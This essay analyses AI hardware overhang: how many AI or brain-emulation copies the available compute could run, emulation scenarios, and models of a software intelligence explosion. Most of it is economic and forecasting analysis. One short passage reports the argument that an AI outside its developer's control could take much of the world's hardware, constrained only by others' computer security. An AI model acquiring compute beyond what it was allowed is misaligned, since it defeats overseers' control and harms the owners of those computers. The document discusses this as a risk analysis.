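The assumption that AI research depends on insights that come in sequence creates the overhang, but it also limits how much the overhang can speed up AI progress. If that assumption holds, a thousand AI researchers will hit the same bottleneck that ten thousand human ones did. Greater serial speed partly relieves the bottleneck, since a mind that runs 32 times faster also has its insights sooner, but it still has to wait for experiments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects AI models to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and adds that the response time of the physical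 world, or of other software, may limit them.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that an AI laboratory has to take the compute for its artificial researchers away from its experiments. If experiments are what limits progress, and the artificial researchers' ideas are no better than those of the best human, the laboratory should run no copies at all. This extreme conclusion depends on human researchers already having more good ideas than the laboratory can test. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a milder trade-off, in which a leading company, by the end of 2027, runs about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute and uses 35% for experiments.

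A million copies may not be able to do a million times the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for dividing up their work and combining the results. Better tools, such as systems that coordinate a team of AI agents, raise the amount of effort a project can absorb. In the past, tools have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. They would have to improve much faster to keep up with the sudden arrival of millions of copies than they have to keep up with ordinary growth in the number of scientists.

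Some evidence also suggests that more hardware does not make a single AI proportionally smarter. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, published a graph showing that computer chess ratings rose in an almost straight line for over thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player 100 points stronger should win 64% of the time. But the line is straight largely because of this scale. Every 100 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by about 1.8, so steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Nobody knows whether Elo ratings or the odds of winning are more like economic or military power.

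The premise is most plausible for work that divides easily. A thousand copies can answer a thousand customers, or look for security holes in a thousand companies, without coordinating. An overhang could therefore disrupt a labour market or a computer network very quickly and still speed up AI research less than one would expect from the number of copies.

### Hardware also speeds up the search

The formula treats the delay as independent of hardware. But *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) notes that faster hardware speeds up the discovery of algorithms, because researchers can run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in the same time. Moravec thought AI performance tended to improve at the same pace as researchers' access to faster hardware. If he was completely right, there would be hardly any delay or overhang.

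A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose finding the software takes a fixed number of experiments, which would need 100 years on the hardware of year 0, and researchers can run twice as many every two years. By year T they will have done

(2 / ln 2) × (2<sup>T/2</sup> − 1)

years' worth of experiments at the original rate. This reaches 100 after just over ten years, when the hardware can run about 36 copies. If the search had taken the full century regardless of hardware, the overhang would have been 2<sup>50</sup>, or about a million billion copies. Making the search ten times harder delays the software only to year 17 and raises the overhang to about 350. When hardware drives the search, the overhang grows roughly in proportion to the difficulty of the problem, and no longer exponentially with the delay.

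Reality is probably somewhere in between, because the search involves both experiment and thought. Still, the right-hand column of the table looks hard to reach with the kind of AI research companies do now, where researchers test an idea by training a model with it. A thirty-year delay needs an obstacle that faster computers do almost nothing to remove, which might be the lack of a theory of how the mind works.

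### Inefficient first versions and other people's computers

The first versions of a program usually use hardware inefficiently. *Measuring hardware overhang* finds that modern chess algorithms need about a hundredth of the compute that older ones did, a gain equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. Its guess is that future algorithms will use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better. The overhang is therefore smaller than it would seem if year 0 is set by estimating how much compute intelligence ought to need, as Moravec did with the retina. If the first human-level AI needs a hundred times that estimate and its software arrives twenty years after year 0, the available hardware can run about 10 copies instead of 1,024.

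Programmers would be able to run the missing copies later, as they made the code more efficient. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running language models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take about 40 months, so with inefficient code the number of copies would rise steeply over that period instead of jumping all at once.

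*Measuring hardware overhang* points out that certain algorithms can't run without specialised chips or a lot of memory. If human-level AI is one of them, the world's older computers couldn't run it and so don't count towards the overhang.

The rest of the hardware already has owners and users. At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents of AI chips were in operation, assuming they took three months to install. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million of these, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together, these five used less than 40% of the total. If OpenAI had finished a human-level AI at that point and gained control of every working AI chip in the world, it would have had about nine times as much hardware as before. That is a significant overhang,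 but it is equivalent to only about six years' delay in the two-year row of the table.

The chips were also in use. Epoch AI reports that supply was tight in 2026 and that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30%. A developer that wanted more chips would have to outbid other customers, which should be easy for a company whose AI can do any job that a person can do from a computer. Long contracts would slow it down, though perhaps not by much. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

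An AI outside its developer's control might not have to pay for hardware. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* mentions the argument that an AI able to get more hardware than its designers intended could probably get much of the world's hardware at once. In that case, other people's ownership of the hardware would limit the overhang only to the extent that their computer security kept the AI out.

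Hardware could also be in short supply, rather than in the surplus that the argument assumes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the compute that each level of capability requires with the compute that chips, power and cooling can supply. In its scenario with the most headroom, infrastructure stays ahead of the software. When infrastructure falls short, the software for a capability exists before anyone can deploy it, and the speed of deployment depends on how quickly data centres are built.

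### Training and running

The 2010 argument compares the available hardware with what one copy needs to run. It leaves out training, which takes far more computation than running a copy. Holden Karnofsky worked out what this implies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that the first human-level AI would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run. He based these figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated AI's computing needs from biology. The compute used in training could then run one copy of the AI for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years.

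The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. If C is the training compute, r the compute that one copy needs each second and T the length of the training run in seconds, the hardware that did the training can run

N = C / (r × T)

copies. Training that took a year gives Karnofsky's developer about 300 million copies, or around 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population by his count. If the developer did the same training in four months, it must have had three times the hardware, and it could run nearly a billion.

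Karnofsky's inputs are guesses about a system he imagined arriving around 2036, and other estimates vary a lot. Amodei expects that the resources used to train a model will be enough to run millions of copies of it. *Counting AGIs* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggesting perhaps 100 million human equivalents.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's existing hardware could run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could do at the time. It estimated that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so that output would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for software tasks that take people an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers.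 Combining the two methods gave 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000. All of these estimates except the last are far above the 10,000 or so people whom Epoch AI counts as employees of the leading AI laboratories.

This gap between training and running undermines the claim that hardware-limited transitions are smooth. In Shulman and Sandberg's early case, running the first AI takes the biggest computer its makers can afford, with hardly any room for a second copy. But if training fills the computer, there is room for millions of copies as soon as training ends. The transition then has a large overhang even though it is hardware-limited, because the developer had to wait for a big enough computer to train the AI. The early case would still describe an AI that took as many years to learn as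 a child does and learned on the same hardware it thinks with. It would also describe a brain emulation (Sandberg modelled the likely arrival date in 2014), since a copied brain has already done its learning.

The claim that a late transition would be more sudden than an early one holds up better. On Karnofsky's figures, a developer that got the software twenty years after it could first afford the training could buy 1,024 times as much hardware for the same money, and so run about 300 billion copies instead of 300 million. But the early transition would also be sudden, since 300 million workers would appear at once. At that scale, useful work and the means of organising it may run out before the hardware does.

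Inference scaling, which improves a model's answers by letting it use more compute on each task, could make a transition somewhat more gradual. Developers have used it since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that if a developer gets its gains by using 100 times more compute per task instead of a bigger training run, the same hardware can serve only 1% as many tasks at once. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 3 million. In an OpenAI demonstration, the o3 model used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, and at that rate the 300 million would become 30,000.

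The price of each copy goes up accordingly. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also predicts that the first human-level systems will cost more if inference drives their performance. They might cost more than the people they could replace. In that case, nobody would have a commercial reason to run millions of them, and researchers could study the systems or show them to political leaders before they had transformed anything.

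How long this would last depends on how fast running costs fell. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every six months. At that rate, a system that started out a hundred times too expensive to use widely would become affordable in a little over three years, and one ten thousand times too expensive in under seven. Both periods would be shorter if hardware also got cheaper, or if the developer had its few expensive copies work on reducing their own running costs.

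## Brain emulation as a test of the argument

The claim that late software causes a sudden transition is hard to test for human-level AI in general, because nobody can list what such a program still lacks. Brain emulation is a better test because researchers have listed what it requires. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a two-day workshop on these requirements with experts on neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the results into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*.

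Like Hanson's uploads, the roadmap's emulations would not require a theory of intelligence. A project would need three things, any of which could be developed last: a scanner that records a whole brain in enough detail, a model of brain cells that turns the scan into a working program, and a computer powerful enough to run it.

Shulman and Sandberg's argument about spare hardware should work for brain emulation if it works anywhere. A copied brain needs no training, so a computer that can only just run one emulation has no spare capacity to run a second.

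### Which technology comes last

Suppose computing power is the last requirement for human brain emulation to be met. The scanner and the cell model already work, so researchers can emulate any brain that is small enough for their machines. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, expects plenty of warning in this case, because emulated animals would show that the method works while human brains were still out of reach. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. If the necessary computing power grows in proportion, and the hardware that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a project with a fixed budget can afford to emulate a mouse about 20 years before it can afford to emulate a person, and at first it can run only one human emulation.

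Budgets don't have to stay fixed, though. Sandberg considers projects that spend from $1 million to $1 billion on computing. A team that emulated a mouse for $1 million and then persuaded a government to spend $1 billion could emulate a human about six months later. The 20 years of warning therefore depends on spending not rising sharply after a mouse is emulated.

A project could also run its first emulation slowly. At a tenth of normal speed, an emulation needs a tenth of the hardware, so it could appear almost seven years before a full-speed one. This would make the change even more gradual. Sandberg mentions this possibility but leaves it out of the model.

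If scanning is the last technology that brain emulation needs, computers may by then have been fast enough for decades, and one scan could be run as thousands or millions of workers on the first day. Sandberg points out that these workers might all be copies of a few people. Outsiders would still get some notice, because scanning is mostly an engineering problem and they can measure how fast it improves. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, another guide to Bostrom's book, notes that microscopes already have enough resolution but scan brain tissue too slowly.

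Society would get the least warning if the cell model were the last required technology to be developed. Sandberg describes a sudden breakthrough, perhaps after society has long dismissed the field as not worth watching. Animal emulations would give less warning in this case, because a model that works for a mouse's neurons may need little change to work for a person's. By then laboratories might have many human scans in storage and far more computing power than they need, so a large and varied population of emulations could appear on the first day.

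The roundworm *C. elegans* is already in roughly this position. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. But as Cogburn points out in *The Simulation That Failed*, nobody has turned the diagram into a simulation that behaves like the worm. Researchers don't know enough about how the cells behave. Hardware is an unlikely obstacle with so few cells, unless each one needs an extremely detailed model.

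### Hanson's changing scenario

In Hanson's 1994 scenario, where computers are ready before the cell model, investors start paying for uploads as soon as somebody shows how to make one, and the transition is sharp. An upload needs no childhood or schooling, so the population can grow as fast as factories build hardware and borrowers finance it. If scanning is expensive, or computers are cheap enough to run the earliest uploads very fast, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might take almost every job.

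He did expect some obstacles to slow the change. Early uploads would have poor bodies or none, and people learn most jobs by watching colleagues, who would at first be humans working at human speed. But he thought delaying uploads would make things worse. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held up the research, so the change would be more sudden and the first uploads would have a bigger advantage over everyone else. He urged researchers to consider speeding the technology up.

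In a footnote, Hanson reached the opposite conclusion about nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble products atom by atom. Delay would probably make that transition less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would keep improving and the gap would be smaller. Waiting helps when the old technology is catching up with the new one, which isn't the case for brain emulation because human brains aren't getting faster.

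Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) describes a slower start. Few investors would pay a trillion dollars for a 1% chance of making an emulation, but once the price of such a chance fell below a billion, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade. Eventually one would produce a sane and cooperative emulation, though it might still cost more to run than a worker's wages. Its makers would then work to cut the cost, with competitors no more than about a year behind, and customers and regulators might take months or years to accept the product. This scenario differs from the 1994 one largely because of hardware. If the first emulation is too expensive to employ, there is time between the proof that it works and the production of many copies.

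Shulman replied the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. Once an emulation costs less than an engineer, the project can stop hiring and run copies of its own best staff. A government could hand it much of the country's server capacity, which might be enough for many millions of them. Shulman wrote the process as

ds/dt = h · e(s)

where s is the stock of knowledge in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. He argued that steady growth requires e to be just the right function of s, and that ten times more hardware would produce an immediate explosion instead.

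The equation doesn't quite support that. If h is constant, multiplying it by ten makes everything happen ten times faster but doesn't change the shape of the curve, so growth that was going to level off still levels off. People would still have much less time to respond, because two years of improvements would take about ten weeks if ten times as many researchers did ten times as much work.

Shulman thought a government could scan a few loyal experts and copy them into a workforce with a single set of aims, which no human organisation has ever had. Hanson doubted the copies would stay so united, because twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman's worry applies most directly if scanning is the last of the necessary technologies to be developed, because only a few people would then have scans to copy.

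The forum post *OpenWorm and differential technological development* says that another of Hanson's posts divided the problem into computing power, scanning and cell modelling. It takes his arguments to favour research on cell models, ideally at the expense of faster computers. That advice makes sense if the most disruptive order puts the cell model last. Following it would also push the world away from the 1994 scenario and towards the 2008 one.

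In Hanson's *Why Age of Em Will Happen* ("em" is short for emulation), the suddenness comes from the technology itself. He expects other software to take over human work gradually, because both jobs and programs vary. But half a brain model may be useless, while a complete one can do almost any human job on hardware that improves much faster than brains do. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares this to picking the lock on a store of advanced machines that another civilisation has left nearby. Better lock picks yield nothing until the door opens and all the machines become available at once.

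A reply in the same discussion questions how sudden the transition to brain emulation would be. People who study brains closely enough to copy them will learn useful things along the way, such as how to reproduce particular mental abilities or make emulations cheaper. That knowledge could spread the change over a longer period. It could also produce some other kind of AI before anyone finishes an emulation.

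### A hundred thousand possible histories

A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result and repeats the process many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios for brain emulation this way. Each starts with a level of detail, drawn from a distribution centred on the electrical behaviour of the parts of individual neurons, which determines the computing power, C, that one emulation needs. The computing budget, B, falls between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.

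He fitted S-shaped curves to random samples of past data on the price of computing, so that progress eventually levels off. He assumed that serious work on scanning begins within 30 years of 2014 and takes about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10. Turning scans into working programs is the hardest part to predict, so he gave it a standard deviation of 30 years from the same starting date.

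If M(t) is the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C. The first emulation then arrives at

T = max(T<sub>hardware</sub>, T<sub>scanning</sub>, T<sub>neuroscience</sub>)

He ran the model on price data from Koh and Magee and on older data from Nordhaus, and also replaced the S-curves with steady exponential growth. The dates below cover only scenarios in which emulation arrives.

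| | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | never happens |
| A quarter of arrivals by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| Half by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Three quarters by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | usually |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | seldom |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | seldom |

Sandberg measured the overhang as "overshoot", the number of emulations that $1 million can run when the first one arrives. An emulation starts to compete with a human worker at about that price. If hardware comes last, the overshoot must be between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford one emulation on a budget of $1 million to $1 billion. No such limit applies when scanning or neuroscience comes last. The densest half of the scenarios stay below 1,000, but the top quarter reach several billion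 and the top tenth reach 10<sup>16</sup>, which is more than a million emulations for every person now alive.

Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these extremes, and there is good reason to discount them. At the optimistic end of his 90% range for 2100, a dollar buys 3 × 10<sup>46</sup> MIPS. He also cites a physical limit of about 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second per kilogram of computer, so a dollar would have to buy some 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit.

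Electricity demand could also delay emulation in the early scenarios. In most of them an emulation uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the whole world generated in 2010. The model leaves out the cost of electricity, so it probably makes the early hardware-limited cases look easier than they would be. When neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, computers have often become so efficient that power hardly matters, which adds to the overshoot.

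Sandberg says that the predictions should be treated with great skepticism and that the inputs are largely his own guesses. Changing only the record of past computer prices cuts the share of hardware-limited scenarios from 56% to 32%. The dates and shares are therefore weak evidence about the future. The relation between the order of arrival and the overshoot is more reliable because it follows from arithmetic, but it too would weaken if faster computers helped neuroscientists finish sooner, which the model does not include.

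### Why a late arrival can still be smooth

In these simulations, the hardware-limited cases tend to come later than the others. This seems at odds with the 2010 argument, which implied that a transition was unlikely to be both late and smooth. Sandberg's own 2014 model produced many such transitions.

The older argument assumes a fixed hardware requirement, so only software can make the transition late. The model lets that requirement vary by many orders of magnitude. In both of the following hypothetical worlds, the first emulation appears in 2080 and affordable computing power doubles every two years. In the first world, a project could afford the hardware in 2040, but the cell model takes another forty years, so the project can run about a million copies on the first day. In the second, brains need a million times as much computing power. The cell model is ready in 2060, but the project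 has to wait another twenty years for better computers and can then run only one copy.

Sandberg's assumptions make the second kind of world common. Scanning must begin within 30 years and usually takes a decade or two, so it is generally finished by late in the century. Computing power can remain insufficient for much longer, especially in scenarios where it levels off just above what an emulation requires. The pattern is even stronger with exponential growth. The median arrival date is 2115, hardware usually comes last, and the overshoot is generally mild.

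An arrival date is therefore a poor guide to how sudden the arrival will be, which depends on how long sufficient hardware has existed before everything else is ready. This doesn't make delay a good policy, because people can't choose how much computing power a brain needs. If hardware is already sufficient, holding back neuroscience only increases the number of copies on the first day. If it isn't, delaying neuroscience makes no difference until the hardware is sufficient.

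### Whether to hurry

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. They also suggested scanning brains before fully understanding them, which would make the initial population of emulations larger, though they were less sure of this and thought it depended more on the scenario. This suggestion is in tension with the advice to work on cell models first. Early cell models help prevent a sudden jump, while early scans reduce the chance that all the copies come from a few people. In both cases, hardware would come last.

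Much of the danger, in their view, depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but it could upset relations between states if processing power is easy to steal. How much a thief could do with stolen processing power depends heavily on the amount of spare hardware. When one emulation needs a billion-dollar machine, a thief who breaks into an ordinary company's computers can't run even one. After decades of hardware overhang, the same theft might provide enough processing power to run an army of emulations.

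Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured doing brain emulation research openly, with free software. But they thought openness might make emulation more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

The main objection to hurrying brain emulation research is that it could also help people build "neuromorphic" AI, which would borrow methods from the brain without copying any particular person. *OpenWorm and differential technological development* raises this concern because such a system might think as well as a human without having human motives. One commenter answered that faster progress on simulating cells would mean running the results on weaker hardware, which would make the transition more gradual. The writer replied that a gradual transition might just give people increasingly powerful AI that they can't direct.

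*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes an exception for a world in which another group has already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but has not yet used them to build a powerful AI. An emulation project would then reveal little that was both new and dangerous, and racing to finish it might be worthwhile. Otherwise, the benefit of a gentler transition to emulation has to be weighed against the harm of brain-like AI arriving earlier, and no one has measured either effect.

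### How close emulation is

Forecasts for simulating the worm have been too optimistic. David Dalrymple, who led one attempt, gave a 76% chance of a complete working simulation by June 2014 and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* reports that no such simulation existed by either date. In 2015 the coordinator of OpenWorm, a separate project that began in 2011, estimated that the project was only 20 to 30% of the way to its goal.

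AI has moved much faster than emulation. The Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) describes a talk by Dalrymple on rethinking uploading in light of ten-year AI timelines, and a talk by another speaker on what AI could do for emulation. Leading AI researchers had never expected much from emulation. In a survey described in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers picked it as one of the approaches likely to contribute most to human-level AI, compared with 46% of respondents at conferences on artificial general intelligence.

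If AI comes before brain emulation, it could do the missing neuroscience, and the computers built for AI would already exist. How many emulations they could run is extremely uncertain. Hanson assumed that emulating a brain at normal speed needs 10<sup>15</sup> instructions a second and 10<sup>15</sup> bits of fast memory. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second, so the Colossus 2 data centre has the processing power for about 1.5 million emulations. Memory would limit the number much further. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need the memory of almost 1,600 chips, and the whole site could hold about a thousand.

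On those figures, the hardware already exists and the overhang grows with every new data centre. But if an emulation has to track the proteins inside each cell, it may need about 10<sup>27</sup> MIPS, which Sandberg treats as roughly the limit of what is feasible. That is nearly 700 billion times the processing power of Colossus 2. If processing power per dollar doubled every two years, a project with the same budget would have to wait about 80 years, and hardware would almost certainly be the last requirement to be met.

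## How far software can improve on fixed hardware

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the number of emulated or artificial workers should grow only as fast as the stock of computers. But an AI that can do AI research could also multiply by making itself more efficient. If it finds a way to run on a hundredth of the computing power, a machine that could run one copy can run a hundred, without any new hardware.

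In a software intelligence explosion, AIs improve AI software, the better software supports more and better AIs, and progress accelerates on a fixed stock of hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether this would happen if the world's hardware stopped growing once AI could do every task in AI research. Hardware would keep growing in reality, but chip factories and data centres take years to build, so the assumption is reasonable for the first months. If the answer is yes, scarce hardware would do little to keep a transition gradual, and regulators who judged AI systems by the size of the computers that trained them would lose track of what the leading systems could do.

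### The feedback loop

Better software lets the same hardware run more artificial researchers, which speeds up research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with imaginary AIs that write papers. At the start, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the computer can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, then four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the two AIs write the next three papers in a month and a half, and the doublings keep shortening so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months.

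What matters is whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much work as the one before. Economists describe this with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If S is the level of software and Q is all the research effort so far, then, in suitable units,

S = Q<sup>r</sup>

To double S, researchers have to multiply Q by 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much effort as the last. If the AI workforce grows in proportion to S, twice as many researchers share that effort. Each doubling therefore takes

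2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, as Eth and Davidson do in their examples.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for four doublings | Growth in software after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 15 months | 13-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6.6 months | about 46-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 4,096-fold |
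| 2 | 0.71 | 2.6 months | infinite after 3.4 months |

The infinity means that the equation no longer holds, as in Solomonoff's model. The value of r must eventually fall, because no program will make a pocket calculator think like an expert, and r is zero at the physical limit. Nobody knows how far that limit is above the level of the first AI researchers.

The transition can be fast even if r is below 1. If r were 0.7 and AI could already do all of AI research, software would improve about 46-fold in the first year. That is more than most estimates of the current yearly improvement from hardware and software combined. Eth and Davidson therefore warn that a pause in hardware growth at that point might not start to slow AI progress until about a year later.

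The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, although in practice they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for this with another number, p, which changes the ratio to 2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup>. Under their median assumptions, p is 0.3. With r at 2, each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, instead of 71%. With r at 0.5, it takes 1.23 times as long, instead of twice as long. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but it speeds up or slows down much more gradually.

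### Estimates of r

Economists have to estimate r from human research, by comparing how fast a field's software improved with how fast its research workforce grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a simple example. Staff at leading AI laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the efficiency of AI software has grown about 2.5-fold. Dividing the logarithm of software growth (0.92) by that of staff growth (0.86) gives an r of 1.07.

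| Field | Estimate by | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |
| Linear programming | Epoch AI | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Computer vision | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | Epoch AI | 1.6 | |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
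| Solvers for logic problems | Epoch AI | 3.5 | |

All but one of the central estimates of r are above 1. Such values are not unusual, since Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for AI chips. Hardware progress has not become explosive because chips don't do the research that improves them.

However, most of the ranges include 1, and the data have problems that the ranges don't reflect. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that existing estimates for AI use how efficiently models are trained, whereas the number of artificial researchers depends on how efficiently they run. Ho and Whitfill measured the research workforce by counting people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. The most serious problem is that compute grew throughout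 the period. If researchers found better algorithms partly because they had bigger computers to try them on, r would be lower once hardware stopped growing. But most of the estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, and counting these would raise r.

Much of Davidson and Houlden's final figure for r is judgement. They start with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision, and double it to 2.8 because training improvements also make AIs more capable. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new sizes of computer to design algorithms for. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because returns will probably worsen by 2030, which leaves 1.2. The doubling is a compromise between small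 machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If they had used a factor of 1.7 instead of 2, with the other steps unchanged, r would have been about 1.0, the threshold between progress accelerating and fizzling out.

The work on r partly answers Thorstad's objection about unsupported growth assumptions, because it replaces an assumption with something researchers can measure and dispute. But forecasters still have to assume that the relation between effort and software will hold far outside observed conditions. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have tested these models against growth of a few percent a year, while an explosion would involve rates many times higher. Other critics mentioned in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) question what more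 "intelligence" would achieve in practice. Measuring r can't answer that question, because software that is ten times as efficient may not be ten times as useful.

### Many weak researchers or a few good ones

Most models of the loop treat a better AI as equivalent to some number of worse ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency determines how much work a given computer can do on tasks AI has mastered, while capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

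If capability lags, people become the bottleneck. Let h be the share of the work that only people can do, and σ the ease with which more of one task makes up for less of another. However many AIs there are, they can raise research output to at most

h<sup>−1/(1 − σ)</sup>

times what people alone would produce. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about sixfold when AI can do half the work and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If efficiency lags instead, AI may be able to do nearly everything, but the computers can't run enough copies to do it quickly.

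A software intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, which means the value of r for each must be above 1. For capability, Tadepalli used data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long a skilled person takes to complete tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, though more than half of the growth came from extra compute. The resulting estimate of r for capability is 3.45, well above the estimate of 1.07 for efficiency.

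Both versions of r were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. That figure depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence, so he says it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, which is a more solid finding. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, so that rate is worth measuring. The model doesn't require AI to automate research completely, which is an advantage. Its main omission is the compute that researchers use for experiments.

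### When researchers outnumber experiments

AI laboratories find out what works mainly by training models and testing them. If hardware stayed fixed and a million artificial researchers arrived, they would have to share the existing machines. Economists describe this kind of constraint with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a·K<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)·L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, human and artificial, with all three equal to 1 today. The weight a is the importance of compute, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace it. When ρ is below zero, neither compute nor labour can fully replace the other. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L<sup>ρ</sup> approaches zero and Y approaches a<sup>1/ρ</sup>. With equal weights (a = 0.5) and ρ at −0.2, that limit is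 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32, so unlimited AI labour, however clever, would make software improve only 32 times as fast as it does today.

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), so the table gives both.

| ρ | Elasticity | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
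| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

The ceiling also depends on the weights, which get less attention. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 411 if compute has a weight of 0.3 and 6 if it has a weight of 0.7.

At the ceiling, extra researchers no longer help, so the amount of useful research done each month stays constant. Software progress then stops accelerating whatever the value of r, because each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as long as the last. Even when r is 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

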